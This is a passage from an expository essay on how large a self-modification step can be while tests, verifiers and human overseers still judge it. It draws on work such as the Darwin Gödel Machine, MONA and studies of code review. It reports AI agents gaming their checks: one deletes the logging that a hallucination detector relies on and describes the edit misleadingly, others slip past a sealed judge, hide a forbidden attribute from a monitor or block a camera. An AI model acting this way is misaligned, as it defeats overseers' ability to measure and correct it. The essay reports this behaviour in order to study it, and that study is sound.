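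They proposed systems that learn from experience and whose self-modifications are fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. Suppose an agent notices that a command called "sync" sometimes deletes files. A fine-grained change adds this one piece of knowledge, which they call a granule. The change is additive because the new granule doesn't overwrite any old ones. It is tentative because the agent treats it as a guess. The agent rates the granule over time by counting how often its predictions come true, and reverts the change by removing the granule if they don't.

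Their proof of concept is AERA, the Autocatalytic Endogenous Reflective Architecture, which grows its knowledge from a small seed. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (Steunebrink, 2017) lists what such an architecture needs. The system must be able to use its knowledge forward, to predict what an action leads to, and backward, to find an action that leads to a goal. It keeps knowledge separate from goals, combines the two when it chooses an action, and simulates the action before taking it. In a 2014 demonstration, AERA learned to take part in spoken interviews by watching people conduct them.

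The evidence for each change arrives after the agent has started using the change. Steunebrink called this a backward-looking "proof" of improvement, and counted it as an advantage that nobody has to reason about a modification in advance. But the resulting guarantee is closer to a promise that the system eventually removes bad steps than to a promise that every step is safe. That is good enough if the agent misjudges how long a command takes, but not if it misjudges which command wipes the disk, because the data could be gone before the system removes the bad step.

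Steunebrink presented these ideas at an AI safety workshop in January 2017, where he also commented on draft principles for AI. One draft required any AI that modifies algorithms, including its own, to retain "verifiable safety of the full new system". He called this approach to self-improvement wrong and unsafe. In his view, developers who judge an AI as a black box, by its results, end up treating symptoms after the fact. They should instead control how it grows by teaching it how chains of actions lead to violations of ethical constraints, testing it under pressure many times, and finishing before it becomes too powerful to switch off. A revised draft asked only for "strict safety and control measures", which he thought still missed the point.

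The dispute is partly about step size. The draft's test applied to the whole system after each change, while Steunebrink wanted ratings for each granule. In his slides, he explains why checking results may not be enough, but not why requiring such a check would make a system less safe.

### A whole new agent at a time

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, describe a coding agent that rewrites its own software, while the language model inside it stays fixed. Each round goes as follows:

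1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. It favours agents with high scores and few children, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent studies the logs of its own test results and proposes one new feature.
3. The parent writes the feature into its code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts a set of coding tasks. If it runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

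Each step adds one feature, but the test applies to the whole agent. On SWE-bench, a collection of real bugs in Python projects, every child attempts ten tasks, the promising ones attempt 60, and the best attempt 200. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks, up from 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The improvements also carried over to a different model. Running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the new one solved 59.5%.

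This gate is very permissive. A child can score worse than its parent and still join the archive. This happened twice in the line that led to the best agent, so a rule that no agent may score worse than its parent would have cut off that line. Admitting low-scoring children does little harm when they run in a sandbox and waste only computing time. The gate doesn't test a safety property, and admitting children that do worse on one would be a strange policy.

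In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix a fault in the agents. When the model's input became very long, it sometimes made up a tool call and its results without running the tool. To detect this, the researchers had the software insert special markers whenever an agent really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call. A perfect score was 2.

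One agent reached 1.67 by honest means, such as deleting tool results it could tell were imaginary. Another reached 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had not solved the problem. It had removed the code that logged the markers, although its instructions said not to change the markers. This left no markers in the logs for the model to copy or the detector to find. Comments in the new code describe the edit as a move to a structured format.

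The researchers had hidden the detector from the agents because they had found this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see the detector. Hiding it was not enough, because it relied on logs that the agents' own code produced. So a step can change the test even if the agent cannot modify the program that computes the score.

### Judging an agent by its descendants

The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses parents largely by their own test scores. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, argue that this confuses being good at coding tasks with being good at producing better agents. Their system instead scores an agent by its clade, the biologists' term for an ancestor and all its descendants:

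clade score = tasks passed by anyone in the clade ÷ tasks attempted by anyone in the clade

In a made-up example, agent A passes 20 of 60 tasks, and its two children pass 40 and 45. Agent B passes 30, and its two children pass 25 and 20. B's own score is higher than A's (50% against 33%), but A has the higher clade score (58% against 42%), so A is more likely to be the next parent.

To test the idea, they waited until each search had finished and found the best score among each agent's descendants. They then calculated how well each method's estimate correlated with that score, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than guessing. An earlier system, SICA (the Self-Improving Coding Agent), also relies on an agent's own score.

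| Method and what it goes by | SWE-bench (60 tasks) | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| SICA: the agent's own score | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine: the agent's own score | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine: the clade score | 0.78 | 0.63 |

To keep the comparison fair, they excluded the branch with the best descendant from the clade score. The correlations give more weight to estimates based on more tests. Without that weighting, the clade score's lead shrinks on SWE-bench, to 0.51 against 0.41 and 0.44, but grows on Polyglot. So the evidence that an agent's own score is a poor guide is stronger than the evidence for the size of the clade score's lead.

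The final agents' scores were also close. After 800 test attempts each, the new method's best agent solved 56.7% of the 60 tasks and the Darwin Gödel Machine's best solved 53.3%, a difference of two tasks. The difference in computing time was clearer, with the new method using 517 processor-hours and the Darwin Gödel Machine using 1,231.

Wang and colleagues also prove that a system that knew exactly how well each clade would turn out could make the same choices as the original Gödel machine. The proof assumes that only the last agent's score matters and that every test is repeatable. These assumptions are reasonable for benchmark tasks in a sandbox, but they leave out the harm that an intermediate state can do, such as the half-finished upgrade of the planner and checker.

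In the 1990s, Schmidhuber and colleagues used the Success-Story Algorithm to judge modifications by their long-term results. At each checkpoint, the system undoes any series of recent self-modifications that has not raised its long-term rate of reward. The unit of acceptance is therefore everything since some earlier checkpoint, rather than a single edit or agent. Waiting has an obvious safety drawback, because if an agent's descendants reveal that it was a bad step, those descendants already exist.

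### How many tests does a small step need?

Smaller steps usually have smaller effects, and small effects are expensive to detect. Suppose a developer runs separate samples of test cases on the old and new versions and compares their pass rates. The standard formula for the number of cases per version is

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²

where p is the typical pass rate and d is the fall that the developer wants to detect. The number 1.96 gives a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (in a two-sided test), and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of noticing a real fall of size d. Near a pass rate of 95%, detecting a fall of one percentage point takes about 7,450 cases per version. Detecting a fall of a tenth of a point takes about 745,000.

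If a developer splits a change that causes a one-point drop into ten edits that each cause a drop of a tenth of a point, each edit needs 100 times as many test cases, and there are ten edits to test. The total rises from 7,450 cases to 7.45 million, not counting tests of the starting version. In general, splitting a change into k equal parts multiplies the number of test cases by k³.

Running both versions on the same cases can greatly reduce the number needed, because only the cases on which they disagree matter. If an edit breaks one case in 1,000 and fixes none, about 7,800 shared cases are enough. But a language model may answer the same question differently from one run to the next. If the two versions disagree on 5% of cases, mostly by chance, detecting the same fall takes about 390,000 cases. A developer who can't run that many can still compare the tenth version with the first. This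 takes only as many cases as are needed to detect a one-point fall, but it doesn't identify the edit that caused the fall.

Real gates use far fewer cases. *MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026) describes a system that detects faked medical scans and improves itself by writing notes and image-analysis tools, while its model stays fixed. A proposed change must not reduce the number of correct answers on the latest 40 images, and then must not reduce it by more than one on 100 others. By a rough calculation, a change that spoils the answers for 2% of images and corrects them for 1% would pass the 100-image test 63% of the time.

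The gate still helped. Accuracy on 4,000 new images rose from 76.5% to 87.9%, and the acceptance test contributed the most of the components Chen and Feng studied. A gate of this size can reject very damaging changes, which improvement often depends on, but it can't support a claim that each accepted change did no harm.

*Veritas* (2026) describes a stricter process for improving a system that writes programs to check agents' work. Each round tries one edit to the system. An automatic filter first rejects the edit if it mentions a particular task or benchmark. The edit is then kept only if it brings the system's verdicts closer to the official ones on a set of validation tasks. Only four of the 32 rounds produced an edit that was kept.

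### Edits that pass alone and fail together

Even a perfect test of each edit can miss the edits' combined effect. In one of Chen and Feng's runs, seven edits each passed as safe, but together they reversed the detector's operating point, the balance between raising false alarms and missing fakes. This could happen if each edit made the detector slightly more likely to call a scan authentic. The original detector wrongly rejected 40% of authentic scans, so any one such edit would help, but all seven together could shift it so far that it started to miss fakes.

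This problem depends on which version the gate tests each edit against. If it tests seven edits separately against the same starting version and then installs them all, nobody has tested the version that goes into use. If it tests each edit on top of the ones already accepted, the last test covers the full combination, but the harm may be spread over several edits, with each edit's share below the tolerance. Chen and Feng added a check that rejects the whole batch if the detector's accuracy on either real or fake images changes markedly.

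Testing every combination of edits is impractical. Seven edits have 127 possible combinations, and 200 edits have 19,900 pairs alone. Untested combinations also make reversible steps less appealing. Suppose a developer accepts seven edits in order, then finds a fault in the third and removes it. The other six have never run together without it. If the fifth relied on the third, removing the third creates a new fault, so removing an edit is itself a step that needs a test.

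Larger steps avoid the problem of combinations because the test runs on the finished combination, but a combination can pass even if one of its parts is faulty. *VERSE* (2026) reports a run in which an AI optimizer rewrote an agent's harness. The first round's winning candidate was a 40-kilobyte package of eight files. It included code meant to rescue tasks that stop early, but the surrounding software rejects the format of that code's output. This optimizer had no tool for testing its drafts. In later rounds it changed less and less, and finally discarded its edits. An otherwise identical optimizer that could test drafts on real tasks used its rounds to develop better ways of testing.

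### Gradual decay and sudden collapse

The systems discussed so far mostly measured whether agents became more capable. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) measured whether agents stayed safe, and found that safety declined when the agents changed their models, memories, tools or workflows.

For models, they studied Absolute Zero, a method in which a language model sets itself coding problems and learns by solving them. They trained two small models this way for 200 steps and, after every ten steps, measured how often the models responded safely to harmful requests. The rate of safe responses fell gradually, even though the training material contained nothing openly harmful. If a fall of ten percentage points were spread evenly over 200 steps, each step would account for 0.05 points. By the formula above, detecting a drop that small would take about three million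 test cases, even near a 95% pass rate.

The results for memory were different. Shao and colleagues tested a simulated customer-service agent that kept records of its past conversations and the ratings customers gave. They tested it every ten rounds for 100 rounds. It remained safe until round 60, when its behaviour suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, between rounds 50 and 60 the agent had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and inferred that refunds please customers. Each test used only ten requests, so exactly how safety changed over the rounds is uncertain, but the highly rated refund is a plausible cause of the decline.

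The first pattern is drift in the strict sense, while the second comes from one bad step. A gate that checks each memory before storing it might have stopped the refund rule, if its tests included unreasonable refund requests. The same gate would probably pass each of the 200 training steps, and only a comparison with the original model would reveal the decline.

Other changes looked harmless to anyone reading them. A coding agent spent three rounds summarizing useful strategies from its own work on software bugs, and its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. Another system spent 20 rounds improving its workflow for ordinary programming tasks, ending with one that writes three answers independently and combines them. Its refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the last stage selected for detailed answers, which are more harmful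 when the request is harmful.

For tools, the researchers gave agents two similar tasks, the first harmless and the second with a security trap. In 65.5% of cases on average, the agent either reused an unsafe tool from the first task or used a safe tool unsafely. Simple repairs worked only partly. For example, telling the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%.

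These results show that selecting changes for performance alone can make an agent less safe, even when nobody attacks it or intends harm. None of these systems had a gate that tested safety, so the results leave open whether such a gate would fail.

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a later experiment on whether such damage lasts. Roesner and Kohno planted misleading tasks in the benchmark of a self-improving system. The tasks involved websites with self-signed security certificates, which ordinary software rejects. The system responded by adding a standing instruction to skip certificate checks. Its successors inherited the instruction and still wrote insecure code for ordinary tasks after further rounds of improvement on a clean benchmark.

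### When a step changes the test

Some steps change the evaluator, which changes the test that later steps have to pass. Pu and colleagues warn that such a step can also invalidate earlier test results.

In *SEAR*, for example, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied agents that write control programs for robots and save useful code and notes in a library for later tasks. One agent saved a verifier, a program that checks whether an attempt succeeded, after calibrating it on 16 attempts. Later sessions relied on this verifier. Of the 699 later attempts it passed, 91% had failed.

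As an invented example, suppose that 1% of attempts succeed, and that a verifier passes every success and 10% of failures. About 91% of the attempts it passes will be failures, even though it rejects most failures. If it were calibrated on 16 attempts, half of them failures, it would have a 43% chance of getting all 16 right. A verifier can therefore judge every calibration attempt correctly when an agent saves it and still be nearly useless on hard tasks, where successes are rare.

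Home-made verifiers may also err more often by passing bad work than by rejecting good work. *OpenSkill* (2026) describes an agent that writes its own tests while it learns new skills. Those tests disagreed with the official ones on 33 tasks, passing wrong work in 25 cases and failing correct work in eight. Wrong passes are more dangerous because the bad work goes into the next version and later changes build on it, while a wrong rejection usually loses just one good change.

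Several groups proposed similar remedies in October 2026. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) points out that a revised verifier can't be judged solely by its own standard, since accepting more changes doesn't make it a better verifier. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, a review by Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026), cites the 91% case and calls for a success check that the candidate cannot rewrite. Such a check can still be bypassed. SEAR used a sealed judge for its final scores, but agents got around the seal in ways such as reading object shapes from the simulator's files.

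In one design, a new verifier must pass its own test before the system adopts it. *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) describes a system that revises both an agent and the verifier that scores its answers. After 256 tasks, the system proposed a verifier with two extra criteria, one for supporting claims with evidence or admitting uncertainty, and one for acknowledging limitations. It kept the old verifier, although both new criteria sound sensible. On a separate set of examples, the new verifier's average accuracy score was −0.02, compared with 0.375 for the old one, and it also did worse on its weakest type of task.

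That test measures how well the verifier judges examples today, not what kind of agent it will produce after 50 more rounds. To measure the longer effect of a change to the improvement process, Pu and colleagues suggest making two copies of the system, changing the process in only one, letting both continue with equal budgets, and comparing the results. If the change is a new evaluator, a judge outside both copies has to compare them, because each copy will do well by its own standard.

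An evaluator can also change by accident. In Chen and Feng's system, a five-character mistake in the scoring code made every comparison a tie. Since a tie counted as a pass, the gate accepted every proposal for a day without any sign of trouble. Chen and Feng then added a health check, which rejects the test's result in any round where the test fails to reproduce at least 70% of the answers that the system is known to have got right.

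*Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) turns these lessons into a rule for changes that no person approves. Such a change may go live only if the platform can restore the previous version exactly and someone has measured how well the verifier separates good changes from bad ones. If either is unknown, the platform refuses the change. Both conditions are necessary because even a good verifier makes some mistakes, which are permanent if the platform can't restore the previous version. If it can restore the previous version but the verifier is poor, the system just changes back and forth.

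The rule doesn't specify the required strength, because a threshold that suits one benchmark doesn't carry over to another. But when a step replaces the verifier, the rule bars any further change from going live unattended until someone has measured the new verifier. If the new verifier turns out to be bad, the developer has to restore the old one and also retest everything that the bad one let through.

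## How large a step can an overseer judge?

When no proof or test can settle whether a change is acceptable, somebody has to judge it. A small change is easy to read, but its purpose may be clear only in combination with other changes. A reviewer can see the purpose of a large change but can easily miss what one of its parts does.

Suppose an agent makes three edits in a month. The first makes the plan checker stop after ten seconds and report whatever problems it has found so far, so that it never hangs. No plan takes more than a second to check, so this seems sensible. The second combines many short plans into a few long ones to save computing time. The third moves file deletions to the end of each plan, so that the agent doesn't delete anything it still needs. Now the checker runs out of time before it reaches the deletions. A reviewer could approve all three edits if they read each one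 separately, but would probably see the problem if they read them together, unless the same batch contained 400 other edits.

An overseer can also record small actions and judge them in sequence, as OpenAI described doing in July 2026. This makes their purpose easier to see, but longer sequences again give the overseer more to read.

### When no single decision matters much

An overseer does not have to judge every step correctly if mistakes do little harm and developers can correct them. Paul Christiano made this idea precise in 2021 by calling a situation low-stakes if people care only about a system's average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. He wanted to separate the problem of finding a good training objective from that of preventing rare disasters.

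In the formal version, the AI makes T decisions. Let Uₜ(y) be the expected utility if the AI outputs y at time t and is aligned (acts as its overseers would want) from then on. Two numbers describe the stakes. The first, ρ (rho), is the most that one decision can matter:

Uₜ(y) − Uₜ(y′) ≤ ρ for any two outputs y and y′

The second, k, is the delay before retraining takes effect. Developers can train the AI on everything up to time t before it acts at time t + k. The goal is for the AI's total utility to fall short of an aligned model's by no more than a constant times ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks over time. But the bound is useful only if ρk, roughly the most harm the AI can do before retraining takes effect, is small compared with everything at stake.

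Christiano argues that the total shortfall equals the sum of the losses from individual decisions. If developers could measure those losses, they could train the AI to reduce them, and standard results about learning from a stream of data would limit the sum. Those results assume a bowl-shaped loss function with no false low points. Neural networks' loss functions don't have this shape, so for them he relied on informal reasons to expect a similar limit.

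The condition depends on what counts as a decision. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day, each call can do at most $5 of harm, and developers retrain the agent weekly. If a decision is a tool call, ρ is $5 and k is 7,000, so ρk is $35,000. If a decision is a day's work, ρ is $5,000 and k is 7, which gives the same product. Retraining daily would lower it to $5,000. But k can't be less than one. If a decision is a model version that works for 90 days without retraining, ρk is at least $450,000, because nobody can correct the model partway through. (The figures are invented, and this calculation is not Christiano's.)

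The $5 limit also has to hold whatever the agent did earlier. If a tool call stays within the limit only because the checker blocks dangerous plans, one call could weaken the checker and the next could do far more than $5 of harm.

A single self-modification can also make retraining ineffective. Suppose an edit stops the agent from saving the records that developers train on. Because Uₜ is calculated as if the AI were aligned from the next decision on, the edit itself may seem almost harmless. The harm comes from later decisions, which developers can no longer correct. Christiano's setting excludes this case, since it requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training. He also said that the low-stakes assumption doesn't cover high stakes created by the training method itself. A developer could therefore treat an agent's ordinary tool calls as low-stakes, but require approval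 in advance for any edit to the checker, the logs or the training process.

Even in a low-stakes setting, people have to recognise bad decisions. Christiano pointed out that if every large change took thousands of small decisions, and people understood none of them, the situation could still get much worse.

### Rewarding each step by itself

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposed a way to train reinforcement learning agents whose strategies the overseer may not fully understand. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to act in ways that earn reward. An agent that earns a high reward by doing something its designers wouldn't want is reward hacking. A multi-step hack requires at least two steps, none of which is enough alone.

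Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such hacks because later rewards also reinforce the steps that led to them. MONA, which stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes that connection:

ordinary training: choose the action at step t to maximize rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

MONA: choose the action at step t to maximize rₜ + approvalₜ

Here rₜ is the immediate reward, and the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer must base this estimate on whether the action looks like a good idea, without seeing how it turns out.

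For example, suppose an agent can either simplify one of the checker's rules or add a test. The overseer gives the simplification an approval of 0 and the test an approval of 1. On its next task, the agent will earn 10 if it simplified the rule, because the checker will miss a harmful shortcut, and 6 if it added the test. Ordinary training adds this later reward to the approval, for a total of 10 for simplifying the rule and 7 for adding the test, so the agent learns to simplify the rule. MONA counts only the approval, so the agent learns to add the test, even though the overseer doesn't know the shortcut exists.

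Farquhar and colleagues tested this in three settings. To isolate the effect of the method, they gave both kinds of agent the same step-by-step rewards and changed only whether later rewards affected earlier steps.

In the first setting, a small language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were valid and correct, not on how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very easy to pass. This model earned more reward than the MONA model but did worse on a separate set of good tests. The researchers ran each method ten times.

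The second setting shows why inspecting a single step may not be enough. The model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application using only the rewritten version. In the invented data, nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the rewritten version.

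Over five runs of each method, both kinds of agent kept the monitor's penalty below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the ordinarily trained agent scored higher than it could have without using nationality, because it had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in its tone. It praised the low debts of a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, but stressed how little money an English teacher with identical finances had left. Changing only the nationality on an application changed the ordinarily trained agent's decisions but not the MONA agent's.

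The third setting was a grid in which an agent earned one point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the round when it detected a box going in, but the agent could block the camera with one box and then score with both. An agent trained with MONA didn't learn to block the camera, while agents trained to look further ahead did. When the researchers made the approval less accurate, agents had to look further ahead to do the task well. But even with very inaccurate approval, agents trained with some planning distances got good results without blocking the camera.

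The benefit disappeared when approval depended on outcomes. In the loan setting, the researchers had a fixed copy of the model finish each task and used the result as approval for the first step. The agent again learned to hide nationality in its summaries, because this influenced the copy's decisions. Designs that judge an agent by its descendants' test scores also reward outcomes, so they lack MONA's protection.

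### How short should the step be?

Farquhar and colleagues define a step as ending when the agent receives a reward or a response it could react to. Natural choices for a step include one turn of a conversation or one request to a website. MONA does not prevent hacks within a single step. In the programming task, for instance, the model could write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

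They therefore advise designers to make each step "the largest unit that they can evaluate accurately". Each step should also be safely smaller than any in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. This may allow quite long steps for a weak agent, but the safe length for an agent far more capable than people might be very short, and nobody knows how short.

Short steps make the overseer's predictions more important, because the agent learns only the long-term plans whose early steps the overseer approves. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this limitation with "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts at first took the move for a mistake, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA loses no performance if the approval perfectly reflects the value of the best possible continuation, but no human overseer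 can predict that well. They don't recommend MONA for current systems, because they consider the risks from those systems limited.

A compromise is to let the agent plan a few steps ahead. This usually improves performance and makes multi-step hacks more likely, but there are exceptions. In one small constructed problem, an agent that looks one step ahead scores 91, while one that looks two steps ahead scores −91.

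MONA also doesn't guarantee that an agent will avoid multi-step hacks. The agent might take the first step by accident, or because of habits from earlier training, and then learn to exploit the result. MONA can't prevent harm that nobody planned, either. Each of the three edits in the example may have been an honest attempt to improve the system. MONA would remove any incentive to make the first edit for the sake of the third, but the overseer would still have to notice what the edits do together.

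### Making the overseer more capable

An older approach is to improve the overseer along with the system. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification for tasks too complicated for a person to judge directly. The method combines solutions to easier subproblems into a training signal for the harder problem.

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a simple version. Let Amp(M) be the procedure in which a person answers a question with help from a model M. Developers train M to imitate Amp(M), which should produce a more capable model, and then repeat the process:

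M₀ → Amp(M₀) → M₁ → Amp(M₁) → M₂ → …

Amplification means giving the person a model's help, and distillation means training a new model to imitate the result. A step is one round of both.

A person deciding whether an upgrade to the checker is safe might ask the model which files the upgrade changes, whether the new checker can read every plan format in use, and what happens if the upgrade stops halfway. After distillation, the new model should be able to answer the original question directly, and the person can use it to work on a harder one.

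The person therefore judges small pieces, although each step produces a whole new model. This works only if the pieces contain what matters. Someone who asked about each of the three edits separately would not learn that the checker can no longer reach the deletions. To find that out, they would have to ask how the edits interact.

The main objection is that distillation is imperfect. If each model is slightly less faithful to what people want than the procedure it imitates, the losses may accumulate over many rounds, as risks per step do. They may also be hard to detect, because the model that helps the person judge one round comes from the round before. The *Overview of 11 proposals* discusses a variant in which the person and model together also inspect M whenever its training target changes. This fixes when inspections happen, but the person still relies on a model that may share M's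 flaws.

Christiano and colleagues showed that the method could learn complex behaviour in algorithmic tasks. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how fast errors would build up if people used the method to judge changes to real AI systems.

### What reviewers actually read

Software companies already have a standard unit for inspecting changes, the pull request. A programmer or AI agent submits a set of edits with a description, and someone else reviews them before they become part of the main program. In principle, the reviewer sees both the purpose of the change and the individual edits, but AI tools can produce pull requests faster than people can review them.

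*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. The number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers had risen to only 1.5 times.

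| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Median size of a pull request | 35 lines | 61 lines |
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

Pull requests remained the official unit of inspection, but they became larger, and people examined a smaller share of them. People approved about half of them without comment. Because the number of pull requests had tripled, reviewers commented on more of them than before, but their effort didn't keep up with the increase.

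The company did not undo a larger share of its changes, and AI-written changes weren't followed by unusually many bug fixes. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. The measures are even weaker evidence about safety. If an edit weakens a permission check, every feature may keep working, so nobody sees a reason to undo it. The study also covers only one company, which gave its developers unlimited use of AI tools.

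Research on open-source software also finds limited human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61% of agent-written pull requests in a set of popular projects had no recorded review, although people may have read some without commenting. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI help were closed without an explicit review.

People can also keep reviewing the same share of changes while reading them less closely. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, examined public code from 224 organizations that work on AI. People continued to review about 80% of the pull requests with no detectable use of AI. But by June 2026, the number of comments per line on the reviewed changes had fallen to 46% of its early-2024 level for those pull requests, and to 36%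 for those with signs of AI use. This suggests that reviewers paid less attention, though it doesn't prove that they understood less.

Reviewers also increasingly learn about changes from an AI's description. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports a survey in which 79% of developers used AI to understand pull requests or guide their review, and 25% used it to decide which changes deserved their attention. An AI summary can help a reviewer see the purpose of a large change, but if it leaves out a harmful line, the reviewer may never read that line.

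### Judging the process or the purpose

For very large changes, a person may judge the process that produced the code instead of the code itself. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes using the AI model Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. The Zig version had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. The translation took 11 days, with Claude writing about 1,300 lines a minute at the busiest point.

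The final change added over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, a person would need 2,000 hours to read it, or about a year of full-time work. Sumner instead divided the work into about 50 automated workflows. In a typical one, one copy of Claude wrote a piece of code and two others looked for faults in it. The reviewers saw only the changed lines, not the first copy's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. They caught errors in code that looked plausible and compiled, including one that would have freed the same memory twice.

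Sumner mostly oversaw the translation process rather than individual edits. He spent about three hours discussing translation rules with Claude, read the resulting guide, and tried the process on three files before applying it to all 1,448. When Claude kept replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty placeholders and writing long comments to excuse workarounds, he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. The problem stopped within hours. A single change to the process can affect thousands of later edits, whether it fixes a problem or introduces one.

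The evidence that the new version worked came mainly from Bun's existing tests, which make about a million checks and don't depend on the programming language. Two days after the first full run, the number of test files with failures had fallen from 972 to 23, and the new version eventually passed on all six types of computer tested. Sumner later reported that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had used the new version since June 17, which means Claude had rewritten part of the software that its own coding agent runs on. Willison (2026) found evidence of the switch in his own copy of Claude Code.

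This shows that one person can direct a very large change without reading most of it, at least when a good test suite already exists. But a translation is unusually easy to judge, because the old program defines the right behaviour. A self-modification meant to change the system's behaviour has no such standard. Bun's tests also measure whether the program works, not whether the reviewers would catch a deliberately hidden flaw.

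Bodkin and colleagues propose choosing the unit of inspection by its purpose. In their comprehension audits, independent auditors select a "contribution", such as a new training method or a completed experiment, which may include hundreds of separate code changes. The people responsible for it must then explain its design, how it works and why they made the main decisions, without help from AI. If they can't, the company must pause any release that depends on the contribution until they can.

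This tests whether anyone understands how the parts serve the purpose, but auditors can examine only a sample. If people fail to understand a quarter of all contributions, 17 random audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand only 5%, it takes 90 audits to have the same chance. The method is better at detecting a general loss of understanding than a single dangerous change. If one contribution in 1,000 is harmful, 17 random audits have less than a 2% chance of including it, and even then it could pass because the people responsible might understand it. No AI company has yet tried the proposal.

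## What unit do developers' safety rules and laws use?

Companies and regulators seldom define a step, but they decide which events call for a new safety assessment. In practice, a step is everything that happens between two assessments. Some rules measure it in computing power or months, and others in training runs, releases or changes to a system's purpose.

A hypothetical case helps compare them. A company assesses and releases a model in January, then releases the next one in June. Between the releases, an agent built on the January model makes 500 small edits to its own tools, while the model's weights stay the same. Most of the edits fix bugs, but one lets the browsing tool fill in forms, another lets it store passwords between tasks, and a third lets it keep working after a task ends. By May, the agent can log in to outside services and change things there with nobody watching, which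 it couldn't do in January.

### Computing power and the calendar

Under its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic would evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training. It would also evaluate them every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. The forum post *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* quotes both rules. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power. A model has four times the effective compute of another if it performs as well as the other would have with four times the computing power in training.

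Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the fourfold trigger and relaxed the other one. A model now needed full testing once six months of fine-tuning and other "elicitation" had accumulated. Elicitation means getting more out of an existing model, and a footnote includes better prompts and agent scaffolding, the kind of software the agent in the example edits. Anthropic used calendar time because it had no way to measure how much such improvements add. The number of edits made in those six months therefore did not affect when testing was due.

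Both triggers compare a model with the last one that went through full testing, not with its immediate predecessor. If each new model has 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the fourth has about five times that of the tested model and triggers an assessment. A rule that compared each model only with its immediate predecessor would never trigger an assessment in this case, however large the total increase became.

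In the example, the 2023 policy would call for an evaluation in April. Under the 2024 policy, the six months run out in July. If the June model has less than four times the effective compute of the January model, nobody has to do a full assessment before July unless the executive responsible for the policy asks for one.

Anthropic (2026) explains on its policy page that it finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline and lengthened the interval to avoid rushed work. The forum post called the new wording weaker and asked for a firm commitment to a full assessment at least every six months.

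A long interval between assessments is safe only if each assessment leaves a margin for whatever may happen before the next. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for a buffer covering a sixfold increase in effective compute, although the next test was due after a fourfold increase. This resembles Scrivens's ball gate. But Anthropic later admitted that its evaluations in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not predict one with confidence. The 2024 policy called for informal forecasts instead.

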